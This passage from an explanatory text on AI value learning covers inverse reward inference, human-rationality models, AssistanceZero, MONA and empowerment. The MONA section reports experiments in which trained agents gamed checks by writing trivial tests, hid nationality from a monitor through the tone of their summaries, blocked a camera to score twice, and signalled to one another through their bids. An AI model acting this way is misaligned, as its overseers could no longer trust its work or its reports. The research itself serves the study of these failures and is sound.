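Watching Anna for longer would not show which pair is right, because the three pairs in the table predict the same behavior in every situation. In the rug example, the robot could have learned more by seeing what she did with the hall blocked. Armstrong and Mindermann make this explicit by assuming that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so further observation would add nothing.

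Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always output π. A person's behaviour alone therefore puts no limit on what their reward function might be. Whatever the robot then does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

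### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

People usually choose among explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They then argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits the person can recover her policy by running the planner on the reward. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
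2. Each pair in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, such as "do what the policy does and ignore the reward". All three are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. Any pair can be turned into its opposite by putting a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward. The true pair and its opposite are therefore about equally simple.

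The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair had a very short program. The argument applies to languages that, like ordinary ones, can briefly express operations such as "put a minus sign in front".

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the three in the table, and they support this with examples. One concerns anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to record the strength of this effect for each product and each person, along with every other bias. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they cannot formally define a "reasonable" pair,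 and say that being able to do so would probably mean having solved the problem.

### Assuming a degree of rationality

Most systems that learn rewards from behaviour settle the matter by assuming that people are roughly rational. The usual formula, called Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability that a person chooses option a:

P(a | θ) = exp(β · Q(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(b, θ))

Q(a, θ) is how much option a is worth to her in the long run, and the sum runs over all her options b. β is her assumed rationality. If β is very large, she almost always chooses the best option. If it is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is negative, she tends to choose worse options.

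Suppose a robot knows that Anna values one product at 2 and the other at 0, and thinks it equally likely that she prefers staples or paperclips. With β = 1, she would choose staples with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, if she preferred them, and with probability 0.12 if she didn't. When the robot sees her choose staples, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) and becomes 88 per cent sure that she prefers them. The table shows how this probability depends on β.

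| Assumed rationality β | Belief that she prefers staples, after she chooses them once | After she chooses them three times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 65% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 12% | 0.2% |

More evidence makes the robot in the last row more certain of the wrong answer. It would make paperclips, and if Anna objected, it would treat her objection as more evidence that she wanted them.

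The robot could try to learn β along with Anna's preferences, but the formula contains β and Q only as a product. A rational person who prefers staples is therefore as likely to make any given choice as an anti-rational person who prefers paperclips. If the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that β is 1 and gives the other 10 per cent to −1, its belief that Anna prefers staples can approach 90 per cent but never exceed it, however often she chooses them.

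### A judgement that the reward does not show

None of the eight parts of a CIRL game is a model of how people behave. The ideal game doesn't need one because it assumes that the person plays her half of the best pair of policies, but designers building a robot for real people have to supply one. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* points out that earlier formal models of assistance, including CIRL, assume that the assistant knows everything that determines the person's policy except her reward. Two robots could therefore have the same objective, the same possible values of θ and the same starting beliefs, yet make different products for Anna because their designers assumed different values of β.

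Some of the assumptions in a human model are ordinary claims about psychology, such as how well people judge the speed of a falling object. Others come close to being judgements about what is good for someone. Suppose Anna sets an alarm every evening to go to the gym and switches it off every morning. One model treats setting the alarm as acting on her values and switching it off as a lapse, so the robot opens the curtains. Another treats switching it off as her real preference and setting it as wishful thinking, so the robot lets her sleep. Both models can correctly predict when she will set the alarm and when she will switch it off.

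Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that choose between such models "normative". Their theorem shows that some assumption beyond behaviour is necessary, but not that it must be a moral one. For Anna's alarm, it might be a claim about which choices she makes while thinking clearly. But whoever writes the model still has to decide whether thinking clearly is what matters. That decision shapes what the robot does for her as much as the reward function does, even though the formal game treats it as part of the robot's beliefs rather than its motivation.

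### How rational the robot should expect people to be

Assuming perfect rationality is a poor choice even when the person is nearly rational. In a follow-up to their navigation experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected a simulated teacher to be. The robot did best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from her actions. If it expected perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted the same route, so she could not show it which one was hers.

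The staples example shows why some noise in Anna's choices helps a robot infer her values. A perfectly rational Anna would choose staples every time, whether they were worth 0.2 more to her than paperclips or 2 more. With β = 1, she would choose them 55 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent in the second, so a robot that knew β could count her choices and estimate how much more she valued staples.

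Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that several kinds of bias can make behaviour more informative about a person's reward function, provided the robot models the bias correctly. They simulated drivers with four possible reward functions that gave different weights to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the robot could do no better than guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when she cared enough about speed. Watching this driver, the robot gave her true reward function a probability of about 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a guess.

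In the same simulations, when the simulated people had various biases but the robot assumed ordinary Boltzmann rationality, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. In one case, a person walked to a small reward nearby because she did not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The robot concluded that the two rewards were worth nearly the same to her.

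### People who are still learning what they like

Boltzmann rationality also assumes that people already know how much each option is worth to them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In a standard multi-armed bandit, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and learns about each option only by trying it. In the assistive version, the person asks for an option, the robot chooses which one she gets, and she finds out how much she likes it. The robot sees what she asks for but not how much she likes what she gets.

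Suppose Anna has never tried porridge, and her robot serves whatever breakfast she has asked for most often. If her first bowl happens to be bad, she asks for toast from then on and the robot keeps serving it, so she may never discover that she would usually enjoy porridge. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot can settle permanently on the worse option when the person always asks for whatever has pleased her most so far. A robot that accounts for her learning can avoid this by serving porridge now and then, less and less often, and otherwise serving what she asks for most. Over time, the fraction of mornings on which she gets the worse option approaches zero.

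They also trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds, each with four options and a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much the help changed the learner's total reward when the robot had the right model of her, and when it assumed instead that she already knew what she liked but sometimes made mistakes.

| How the simulated person learns | Right model | Assumes she already knows |
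|---|---|---|
| Usually repeats what has worked best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays with an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Chooses each option as often as she thinks it likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the wrong model, the robot left four of the five learners worse off. Even with the right model, it slightly hurt the person who followed a nearly optimal strategy, which the researchers attribute to imperfect training.

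The person who switched after every failure gained most from a robot that understood how she chose. Alone, she would have kept leaving good options after one bad result. But the robot could tell exactly from her next request whether the last option had pleased her, so it could learn carefully on her behalf. Together they did almost as well as the best learner did alone.

No real people took part. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, one of the researchers still thought the work's main idea was right, because people often discover their preferences only through experience. But the researcher thought the setting might be too simple to be interesting, and noted that the paper gave little idea of how to model human learning in practical algorithms.

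### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person will ever be perfect, so it is important to know whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors can cause large ones. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose actual reward is far from the one the robot infers. This person departs from the model only at the actions that happen to be in the record. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave like this.

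They also prove a more encouraging result. If θ̂ is the reward parameter that the robot infers and θ* is the true one, then on average

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

D measures how far the person's real behaviour, in the situations she meets, is from what the model predicts for someone whose reward is θ*. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of each action changes with θ. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, and halving D halves that limit.

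The result requires that once a person prefers an option, making it more valuable never turns her away from it. This is natural for a choice between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it fails. They also assume that the data would identify the right reward if the model were correct.

To test the result on real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had travelled far enough sideways. A robot that assumed near-perfect play would tend to infer that they were aiming for somewhere closer. The robot's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the researchers made its model of the player closer to the real players.

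The experimenters had chosen the pad's position, so they knew what the players were trying to do and could measure how badly they did it. Outside the laboratory, D can't be measured this way, because it compares the model with the person given her true reward, which isn't known. A model can predict her behaviour perfectly while getting her reward backwards, as the anti-rational explanation of Anna's staples does. Better predictions of behaviour therefore don't always mean that D is shrinking.

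A model can also be wrong about which options someone had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys the more brightly packaged of two products because she couldn't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realize this infers that she likes bright packaging. In extreme cases, an error about her options can lead the robot towards the opposite of what she wants. According to the paper, some errors do much less damage than others, so designers who are unsure what options a person had could lean towards the less harmful kind.

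### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

Designers have tried several ways to have a robot learn a person's biases from data. Rohin Shah and others proposed learning them from demonstrations of many similar tasks but, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance* estimates a person's reward and her biases together while it advises her. Its model supposes that she first thinks of the best action she can, then compares it with the assistant's suggestion. If the suggestion seems to her to be worth d more than her own idea, she accepts it with probability

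exp(β₂ · d) / (1 + exp(β₂ · d))

where β₂ is how reliably she makes this comparison. If she rejects good advice, the assistant can infer either that she wants something else or that she misunderstands the problem, and it plans its later advice to find out which. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock, an assistant that allowed for biases did better than one that did not.

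This works because the designers list the possible biases in advance. The list may include short-sightedness or a mistaken view of the problem, but nobody would include a tendency to always choose the worse of two options. Leaving that tendency out is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and few people would dispute it.

### Whether a partial model is enough

Armstrong and Mindermann still hoped that a robot could infer human values from data if it were given a few normative assumptions. People judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since behaviour alone cannot support such judgements, people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

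The simulations support a limited version of this hope. Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a robot that was given the type of a person's bias, but not its strength, often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Modelling short-sightedness with the wrong mathematical form was still better than not modelling it. In the assistive bandit, a robot trained to help people who usually repeat what has worked best also helped three other kinds of learner, though usually less than a robot with the right model did. But people who usually repeat what has worked best lost reward when the robot was trained for any other kind of learner.

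A language model trained on human writing might serve as a human model, since it can predict much of what people do. Prediction alone would not solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who predicts the person perfectly. But a language model also learns how people explain each other's behaviour. It might predict, for example, that most people would call it a lapse when Anna switches off her alarm. A designer who builds that judgement into a robot is assuming that people's usual explanations are roughly right. The explanations can't justify that assumption, because they are human behaviour too.

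Designers can also give a robot several models of the human and let it remain uncertain about which is right, as with the robot that could never be more than 90 per cent sure about staples. That uncertainty would give the robot a reason to ask Anna more questions, but it would still need some model of her to interpret the answers, as the robot did in the off-switch game.

### Whether approval avoids the problem

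An agent that only has to predict Anna does not need to separate her values from her mistakes. All three explanations of her staples predict the same choices, so an imitator can use any of them. The same is true of an approval-directed agent that predicts the rating she would give today. These agents avoid the problem, but their behavior reflects her mistakes as well as her values.

Christiano wanted approval-directed agents to follow a person's considered judgement, which raises the problem again in another form. Someone has to decide how long she must think, who advises her and what they tell her before her judgement counts as considered. Wei Dai objected that such judgements are hard to predict, because an agent would need a model of the person thinking at length. Armstrong and Mindermann's examples suggest that there may also be no single judgement to predict.

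One example is the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied it in 1974, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for one of the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people describe their own values. They conclude that a person's own assessment of her rationality cannot settle what she wants, since it depends on her history and on how others present the issue to her.

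Anna might similarly approve of being woken for the gym if she had just spent an hour talking with her doctor, but disapprove if she had spent it with a friend who thinks she works too hard. The designers of an approval-directed agent have to choose between these conversations or say how to combine them. The designers of an assistance game make a similar choice when they decide whether Anna's evening or morning behavior reveals her preference.

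The approval design does have the practical advantage that designers can sometimes test the agent's prediction. They can create the conditions they specified, by giving Anna the hour and the advice, and compare her answer with the prediction. They can't check in this way whether a human model has divided her behaviour correctly between values and mistakes. Testing the prediction doesn't show that they chose the right conditions, but other people can at least see what they chose and object to it.

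## Experiments in simulated environments

Researchers can check whether a model of a person separates her values from her mistakes only if they already know her values, as they do in a simulation. A typical experiment hides a goal from an agent, or gives the agent a faulty score for reaching it, and measures how much of the true goal the agent achieves.

### From a small grid to a building game

In a 2016 navigation study by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot on a small grid lost less reward after watching a simulated teacher than after watching an expert. In one example, two places had high rewards. The robot that watched the expert learned little beyond the location of the better one, whereas the teacher's route highlighted both. The robot always assumed it was watching an expert, and a program chose the teacher's route by working out what the robot would infer under that assumption.

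Few researchers built on this work in the years that followed. Those who did mostly ran experiments in small grids with about ten possible rewards and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. By 2022, developers had settled on RLHF, a cruder method in which no person acts alongside the AI and the AI doesn't have to track how unsure it is about what people want. On the pessimistic view, assistance games were too hard to apply to large models, and researchers learned little from them even as theory.

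*AssistanceZero* challenges the claim that assistance games are too hard to solve at scale. For the paper, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, but only the person can see the blueprint. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing.

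The hidden parameter θ is the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point when either one brings the building one block closer to the blueprint, and lose 1 point when either one takes it one block further away. The blueprints are scaled-down copies of houses that people had designed freely for an earlier project. The researchers tested the assistants on houses that did not appear in training. They estimate that there are more than 10^400 possible goals.

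An assistant can help a person build a house before it knows much about the blueprint. Once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out whatever the rest of the house will look like, but it needs specific knowledge of the blueprint to place the final decorations.

### Predicting the house and planning with the prediction

The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, but the resulting assistant built almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it mainly learned not to place any. The reward also depended on the person's moves, which made it harder to determine which of the assistant's moves had helped.

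Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly. But the researchers warn that this changes the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so it could place the blocks itself. It could do this even if it knew exactly what house the person wanted.

They then designed an algorithm that separates predicting the house from choosing what to build. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached a superhuman level at chess and Go. A single neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

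- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the reward still to come
- a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house
- a prediction of the person's next action

The assistant uses these outputs in a tree search, which tries out many possible continuations before it makes a move. For each continuation, it picks an action for itself, draws an action for the person from the prediction, and works out what the building would look like. It then estimates the reward as

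Σ p(θ) · R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where p(θ) is the probability it gives to each blueprint. This is the loyal butler's sum, with the predicted blueprint as his belief and the shared reward as his employer's satisfaction.

Suppose the network gives a 70 per cent probability that the person wants a wooden block in an empty corner. Placing one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so the assistant has reason to do it. At 40 per cent, it would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, and the assistant would do better to wait for more evidence from the person's moves.

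The table shows how the assistants did with a simulated person who copies human play.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building moves | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Tree search with learned predictions | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| The same, with the search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

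In a separate test, the assistant stopped helping altogether when the network's memory of earlier moves was removed. This fits the theory, in which the robot's belief about θ contains all the useful information from the past.

The system in the last row of the table keeps belief and objective separate during training, but not necessarily afterwards. During training, the search multiplies beliefs by rewards and sums the results, and the network learns to choose the actions that the search would choose. The trained network can choose them without the search, so the finished assistant no longer needs to compute the sum. Finding its objective would then mean looking in the network's weights, as with any other trained policy.

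### Choosing a simulated person

The assistant trains with a simulated person, so its designers have to decide how that person behaves. They compared eight human models. Two learned by reinforcement learning to build the house efficiently. Three copied recordings of five people, who played 18 games, half alone and half with an experienced player as their assistant. The other three combined copying with search, looking for moves that earn reward but favouring those that people tend to make.

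The table compares four of the models with real people building alone. The prediction error is log-loss, the measure used to train imitators, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
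| Copying | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Copying with search | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-seeking models built much faster than people and predicted their moves badly. The copying models predicted the moves well but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. Copying with search came close to people on both measures. The assistants trained with the two reward-seeking models did worst when paired with the other simulated people. The reward-seeking model trained with PPO approximates Boltzmann rationality, so this is further evidence that assuming people are Boltzmann-rational can mislead an assistant.

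Copying with search has a setting that balances reward against resemblance to people. The researchers chose a value that kept prediction error fairly low and made the simulated person build at about human speed. They could choose sensibly because they knew which house each player was trying to build.

### Help for real players

The researchers also trained assistants in two ways that resemble common methods for language models. In one, a network learned to predict a builder's next move without seeing the blueprint, and it acted only when it was confident. This resembles GitHub Copilot, which suggests how a programmer's code might continue. In the other, they trained the same network further to copy the experienced human assistant, which resembles the supervised stage that comes before the reward training in RLHF. With a simulated person who combined copying and search, the results were:

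| Assistant | House completed | Person's building moves | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next move | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The gap is large, but the assistant that copied a human learned from only nine recorded games of assistance, whereas language models learn from enormous amounts of text. The comparison also leaves out RLHF itself, which would have required someone to judge single moves. The researchers point out that it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more useful than a step up.

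Sixteen people then played the game, each building the same house five times: once for practice, and then alone, with the copying assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with an expert human, in varying order. The researchers didn't tell them which assistant was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of the copying assistant at 1.7 on average, the assistance-game assistant at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building moves with the assistance-game assistant than alone. The researchers accept that a sizeable gap remains between their assistant and the expert.

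Participants were impressed by how the assistant took corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant broke the others, though it had no rule requiring it to obey. A builder rarely breaks a block that belongs in the house, so the broken block was strong evidence about the height of the whole wall. The assistant shared the person's reward, so it had reason to act on that evidence. In theory, assistance games should produce this kind of correction.

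The game is also an easy case. The blueprint was on the player's screen, so she knew exactly what she wanted and had no reason to change her mind. The assistant had trained on thousands of similar houses, so a lower wall was well within the range of designs it considered possible. The game did not include a player who was mistaken about the house, or who wanted the assistant to stop when it expected to do more good by continuing.

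### Approval one step at a time

Approval-direction has had a similar test. *MONA*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a training method whose aim they compare to Christiano's 2014 proposal. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the largest sum of present and future rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

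The myopic method trains it to choose the action that scores highest on only two terms:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with foresight, but the foresight has to come from the overseer.

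The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps. In the first experiment, the agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed.

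Suppose a correct test earns 0.1 whether it is thorough or trivial, and the agent's programs pass 60 per cent of thorough tests and all trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the agent with an average of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for writing a thorough test and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for writing a trivial one, so it favours trivial tests. The myopic method credits the agent with 0.1 for either, which gives it no reason to prefer trivial tests.

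On a problem that asked for a sorted list, the agent with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always gave the same answer. The myopic agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, but the myopic agents scored higher on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

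### Hidden nationality and a blocked camera

The second experiment tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning from a monitor. The same language model summarized invented loan applications and then accepted or rejected them from its summary alone. A monitor penalized the summary for any mention of the applicant's nationality. By design, the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and it matched the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for each correct decision and −1 for each wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

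The agents with ordinary training scored higher than the myopic agents, and the monitor hardly ever caught them. The ordinary agents had learned to describe English applicants in a more doubtful tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, but the myopic agents' scores did not.

The ordinary agents seem to have refined the trick during training. Early on, an untrained copy of the model could use their summaries to make profitable decisions almost as well as they could. By the end, the agents did much better than the copy with the same summaries, which suggests they had learned to interpret the hints in their own summaries.

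The third experiment used a small grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the myopic agent pushed in one box, as the designers intended.

| Experiment | The flaw in the score | Agent with ordinary training | Myopic agent |
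|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and programs | Nobody scores how much the tests cover | Writes trivial tests and wrong programs | Writes varied tests and better programs |
| Loans | Nationality predicts the "correct" decision | Hides nationality in the tone of the summary | Ignores nationality |
| Boxes | A blocked camera can't end the game | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box |

The researchers also started a myopic agent from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed this behavior. So the method can correct an agent that already cheats. But the approval in this experiment came from the value function of a policy that did the task as intended, so the simulated overseer knew the right answer. When the approval contained random errors, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task reliably, which made cheating more likely.

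An experiment with bidding agents was inconclusive because no lasting reward hacking emerged for the method to prevent. The researchers expected agents with ordinary training to learn to divide the auctions between themselves and win at very low prices. These agents sometimes tried this, in one case by encoding their spending limits in their opening bids, but they ended up bidding like the myopic agents.

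### What the overseer has to foresee

The protection against reward hacking depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the results of passing the agent's summary to a fixed decision-maker. The agent learned to sway the decision-maker through the summary's tone, and reward hacking returned. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step looks good to the overseer beforehand, not how it turned out.

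This means that if Anna approves of a step that later proves harmful, the method cannot adjust her rating of that step to reflect the harm, because an agent could then learn to produce outcomes that only look good. She can still learn from the result and rate similar steps differently next time. The researchers suggest that she could also consult better-informed advisers, but she would then have to worry about their motives. In the loan experiment, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing the reason for the forecast.

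Even with good approval, the agent can still exploit flaws within a single step. In the programming experiment, it could have written a program that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. It can also gain by misleading the person who approves a step. In the researchers' causal diagram, the agent has an incentive to influence its present approval, but none to influence later states or rewards. The method also doesn't control motives that a model acquires elsewhere, so a model might cheat even if this training never encouraged it.

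The method also limits what an agent can learn. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, and an overseer who thought so would have rated it low. The researchers place the myopic agent between an imitator and an ordinary reinforcement learner. They prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from each resulting situation, the best myopic agent does at least as well as the expert. If it reflects how well the best possible player would do, the agent plays optimally. Ordinary training can find high-scoring strategies that no overseer would recognize as good, and some of them will be good only according to the score.

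In 2025, the researchers did not recommend the method for existing systems because they thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. They wanted to understand the method before they needed it. They acknowledged that a myopic agent could find a long cheating strategy by chance if its first steps happened to earn approval, but they thought this much less dangerous than an agent that searched for such a strategy.

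### Helping without estimating a reward

Another design tries to help a person without estimating her values at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase her empowerment, which is a measure of how much her actions affect what happens next. The assistant maximizes

Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ ; s⁺)

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is a later state of the world, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The expression does not include θ.

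Suppose Anna is equally likely to turn left or right in the hall. If boxes block the way to the study on the left, she ends up in the kitchen whichever way she turns, so the mutual information between her choice and her final location is 0 bits. If the robot clears the boxes, her choice determines whether she ends up in the study or the kitchen, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The robot has a reason to clear the boxes without knowing whether she ever wants to go to the study.

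The researchers prove a link between empowerment and reward. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, can reach every state and is equally likely to have any of a wide range of reward functions, then over a long enough horizon

√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) · (her average reward)

where β is her rationality and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees some reward on average. The average covers all the reward functions she might have, and the result doesn't say how well the assistant serves the one she does have.

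The first test was a grid in which a simulated person walks to a goal and the assistant can move obstacles. With two obstacles, the new method did about as well as an earlier empowerment method. With more obstacles, it did much better than the earlier method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The second test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated player that copies people. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

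| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Empowerment did best in every kitchen. The system that inferred rewards did no better than random moves in the ring, barely better in the asymmetric kitchen and much worse in the cramped room. One failed attempt to infer rewards in a game of this size, with no real people taking part, does not show that assistants are better off without a belief about what people want.

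In the ring kitchen, the assistant waited for the player to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to it. A reward-maximizing cook might instead have finished a second pot that was nearly full. The assistant followed the player's lead because that gave her action more effect.

A robot can follow Anna's lead without doing what she wants. The researchers give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. The couple will have fewer choices of holiday afterwards, so an assistant that valued only their options would have a reason to hinder them. Anna might similarly choose to have fewer options by asking her robot to lock away the biscuits. A robot in an assistance game could treat the request as evidence about θ and lock them away, while an empowerment robot would count the lost option against doing so. The empowerment robot also holds no beliefs about her values that she could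 correct. Its designers have to choose whose empowerment counts, and the researchers note that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an agent that tries to make someone powerless.

### What the simulators supplied

The researchers had the true goal in all these environments, and their results partly depended on it. The building assistant learned to predict blueprints because its training data included the correct blueprint for each game, and it learned to value good blocks because the simulator counted them. Nobody can give a household robot the correct θ for a thousand sample families. In the cooking and loan experiments, the researchers needed a true score only to judge the results, but without it they would not have known that the myopic agents had done better, because the ordinary agents had higher observed scores.

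The experiments also provide little evidence about whose verdict should win when an agent and a person disagree. The builder was right about her house by definition. In the programming task, the overseer's approval was incomplete but not mistaken, since the overseer rewarded correct tests and ignored their coverage. Testing this question would require a true goal that does not depend on the person's judgement, and an agent with good evidence that the person is wrong.

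*AssistanceZero* is good evidence that assistance games are not too hard to solve. Earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this larger one produced an assistant that real people found useful. *AssistanceZero* is weaker evidence about large models, because the network was small and the person and the assistant communicated only through blocks, not words.

The researchers sketch how the approach might extend to chatbots. The person's and the assistant's messages would be the moves, and θ would be a written description of a task that the assistant can't see. One language model would play the person, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because a vague first message would leave it unsure of θ. It would gain little by fooling the simulated person, since the judge would know the task and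 give it a lower score. For programming, the researchers suggest replacing the judge with tests that the person can't see, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs that the person had missed.

In Minecraft, the simulator could count the correct blocks, but in the chatbot version a judge decides the reward, so an assistant that could fool the judge would be rewarded for it. The assistant would still have to find out the person's hidden task, but a rating would again shape its motivation.

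## Where values sit after training on human feedback

Chatbot developers already use people's judgements to shape a model's behaviour, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They never write down a belief about θ or an objective that mentions it. Different groups of people supply different kinds of training data, and their influences are combined in the finished model, so finding out where its values came from requires examining each step of training.

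### From comparisons to a policy

OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, from GPT-3, which it had pretrained on internet text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the procedure:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good replies to prompts, some of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these replies, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is the reference model.
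2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies written by models. Ranking nine replies settles 36 pairs.
3. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two replies a contractor would prefer.
4. They trained a copy of the reference model with the PPO algorithm on about 31,000 prompts. Each reply earned the reward model's score, minus a penalty for departing from the reference model.

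The third step uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a rater prefers B is

P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance that a rater chooses B. If B leads by 1 point, the chance is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives a high probability to the choices that raters made. The formula is the Boltzmann formula with two options and a rationality of 1, so RLHF also assumes a model of human choice, in which raters know how good each reply is.

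Raters' comparisons determine only the gap between scores. Scores of 10 and 11 predict the same choices as scores of −1 and 0, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point separately, by giving the contractors' own replies an average score of 0. In the off-switch game, the robot needed to know whether clearing the fridge was worth more than doing nothing. Comparisons can't show this unless doing nothing is one of the options raters compare.

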